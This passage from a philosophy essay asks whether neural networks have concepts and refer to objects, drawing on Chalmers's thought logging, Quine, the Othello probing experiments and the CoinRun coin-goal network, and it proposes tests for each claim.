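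Some of the rival explanations may also be the same explanation in different forms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent. Applying it could reduce the number of rival explanations, but probably not to one, since Méloux and colleagues counted explanations that differ in the algorithm or in where the network carries it out.

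Experiments of this kind don't help decide whether a network represents rabbits or rabbit stages. That question is also unsettled for people, so it is no reason to deny that a network has a concept.

### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers thinks understanding an AI system takes more than a list of its active concepts. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system represents something as a fact or as a goal. He proposes *thought logging*, which would record over time what a system treats as true, how probable it considers things, and what it aims at. A log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move.

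Chalmers uses a broad notion of belief and desire so that his proposal does not depend on whether machines have minds. Even a thermostat counts as having both, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This makes it easier to start logging, but it also makes an entry in the log weak evidence of a concept.

Chalmers uses two ideas, shared by many philosophers, to decide what a state represents. A state may represent cats because cats usually cause it, or because it leads to behaviour directed at cats. Probes provide evidence about a state's causes, and interventions provide evidence about its effects. Chalmers finds this approach closer to that of David Lewis, who allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about a person, than to that of Quine and Davidson, who interpreted people from behaviour alone. For a network, the physical facts include all its weights, its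 activations and its training history.

Some of this already works on a small scale. Jiahai Feng and colleagues built probes that find names and countries in a language model's activity, and another that finds which name goes with which country. Together, the probes produce entries such as "Greg lives in Italy". This goes beyond listing active concepts, but the method covers only a few kinds of fact chosen in advance. Chalmers knows of no comparable method for goals.

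*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) objects that there may be no unique log to recover. If a system's beliefs and goals are whatever makes the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets may do so equally well, and the log will then depend on the interpreter's choices. The paper concludes that researchers must either give up this account of belief or justify stricter constraints on interpretation.

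Chalmers could give up the account, at least in part, because he also counts the causal links between a state and the world as evidence. But he admits that no complete theory of this kind exists, and that theories based on use often leave a lot undetermined. The objection is therefore a fair warning against treating one log as the only correct one. It has less force against a log that records only what all good interpretations have in common.

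The coin game raises a more practical difficulty. During training, a log could have recorded the network's goal as either "get the coin" or "go right". Later tests counted against "get the coin", but the part of the network that chose the moves favoured going right, while the part that estimated rewards favoured the wall. No single goal fitted both parts. That is a determinate fact about the network, and a log with one line for "goal" would have hidden it.

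Some researchers reject the idea that a network's activity represents things outside it. Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, argue that this idea comes from a philosophical picture of the mind and not from the technology. In their view, when engineers use a list of numbers from a network to classify images, the numbers are "representations for the scientist". Gershenson, in *Adaptive Development of Koncepts in Virtual Animats*, had similarly held that nobody could open a system and find its concepts, because the concepts are in the observer.

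Interventions make this position harder to hold. When researchers altered the activity for one square in the Othello experiment, the network's moves changed as they would have if the board had changed, and this effect did not depend on an observer. Sceptics can reply that the activity influences the moves without representing a disc. But they must then explain why the moves were right for a white disc on that square, and it is hard to see how they could do so without mentioning the board.

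### Pronouns without mice

Unlike a cat, which responds to mice but has no pronouns, a language model trained only on text easily produces "it", "another" and "every" without ever having encountered a mouse. If using such words correctly were enough to show that a speaker takes there to be objects, language models would have met that standard long ago.

Suppose a model produces the sentence "There is a mouse behind the stove, and it is asleep." By Quine's test, the sentence can be true only if there is a mouse. The same holds when the sentence appears in a novel or comes out of a talking toy, so the test does not show whether anyone accepts it. To conclude that the model takes mice to exist, an observer needs separate evidence that the model accepts what it produces.

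Philosophers disagree about whether there is evidence that language models have beliefs. Chalmers cites Murray Shanahan, who argued in 2022 that people should not describe the models as having them. Chalmers thinks that a model probably has a belief, at least in his broad sense, if it gives the same correct answer to a question however the question is worded. If the answer changes with the wording, he suggests that the model has no stable belief, much as people are sometimes in between believing something and not believing it.

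Another question is what connects the word "mouse" with mice. A model trained only on text starts with sentences that have pronouns, which the child in Quine's account learns later. The stimulus meaning of the model's "Mouse" would contain only strings of words, such as descriptions of something small and grey with a long tail. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone.

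Against this, Chalmers suggests that models may inherit the meanings of their words from the people who wrote their training text, citing work by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Similarly, a person who has never seen an aardvark can learn the word and use it to talk about aardvarks, though that person, unlike a text-only model, has seen other animals. Quine could accept a version of the suggestion, since English speakers take English words at face value and will read the model's "mouse" as true of mice. But this settles only how to read the model's sentence, and it applies equally to the talking toy's.

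Chalmers also thinks that models can represent the structure of the world beyond language. The Othello network supports this view, because its activity encoded the board position even though it learned to predict moves without being shown a board. But the probes found "black on e4" or "white on d5", which is feature-placing of the kind Strawson described. Discs in Othello change colour but never move to another square, so the network never had to distinguish one disc from another just like it.

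A story would be a better test of whether a model's pronouns function as Quine expected variables to. A researcher could turn the test with two identical balls into a story in which Ann bounces one ball and the balls then change places several times. At the end, the researcher would ask where the ball that Ann bounced is, and the model would have to connect that phrase with one ball's path through the story. If the model did well on long stories unlike those in its training, the researcher could swap the parts of its activity that correspond to the two paths and see whether the answer changed.

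Success would show that the model can follow one thing through a description, which is a large part of what pronouns are for, but not that it could follow a ball it saw. Many language models now also accept pictures, as the bridge feature illustrates, so they have an indirect link with stimulation. Researchers can give those models the same test in words and on video.

### Three claims about the coin

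Someone who says that the game-playing network "knows about coins" could mean any of three things, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence from behaviour | Evidence from inside |
|---|---|---|
| It discriminates coins | It acts differently in levels that are alike except for the coin, wherever the coin is | A probe finds the coin in places that were not used to train the probe |
| It has a concept of coin | It uses the difference for several purposes and corrects some of its mistakes | Altering one feature changes all those uses together |
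| It refers to coins as objects | It distinguishes a coin it met before from another just like it, and can generalise about coins it has not met | Exchanging its records of two coins' paths changes which coin it goes to |

Even the first claim is doubtful for the network that always saw the coin on the right. Langosco and colleagues found that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates of reward. It collected misplaced coins slightly more often than a network that could not see them would have, so it may have been weakly sensitive to them. *CoinRun* reports that a trained network of this kind did 3.63 percent better than a program that cycled through rightward moves, but suggests that the network may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. There is a much stronger case that a network discriminates coins if it trained with them in many places.

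All that network does with coins is go to them, much as the frog only snaps. To support the second claim, an experimenter could train it to collect coins in some rooms and avoid them in others, then introduce a new design of coin in one kind of room and test whether the network treated it correctly in both. She could also add counterfeits that look like coins from a distance. A network that approached one, turned away when the difference became visible, and was less easily fooled the next time would have corrected a mistake about coins. To do this, it would need to keep learning during the test, which a network with fixed weights can do only if it has some form of memory.

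The third claim is false of the networks Langosco and colleagues trained. No experiment is needed to show this, because the networks were feedforward and carried nothing over from one picture to the next. Suppose there are two identical coins, only one of which gives a reward, and they either swap places behind a wall or stay where they are. Both histories can end in the same picture, and the network must then respond to both in the same way, so a description of it in whole occasion sentences leaves nothing out.

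If a network with memory went to the right coin, and swapping its records of the two paths then sent it to the other one, we would have better evidence that it kept track of a particular coin than any we have for dogs or cats. Quine would still ask whether it could represent that there is *some* coin in a room it has never entered. An experimenter could test this by telling the network that a closed room contains a coin, without saying which coin or where, and seeing whether it searched until it found one.
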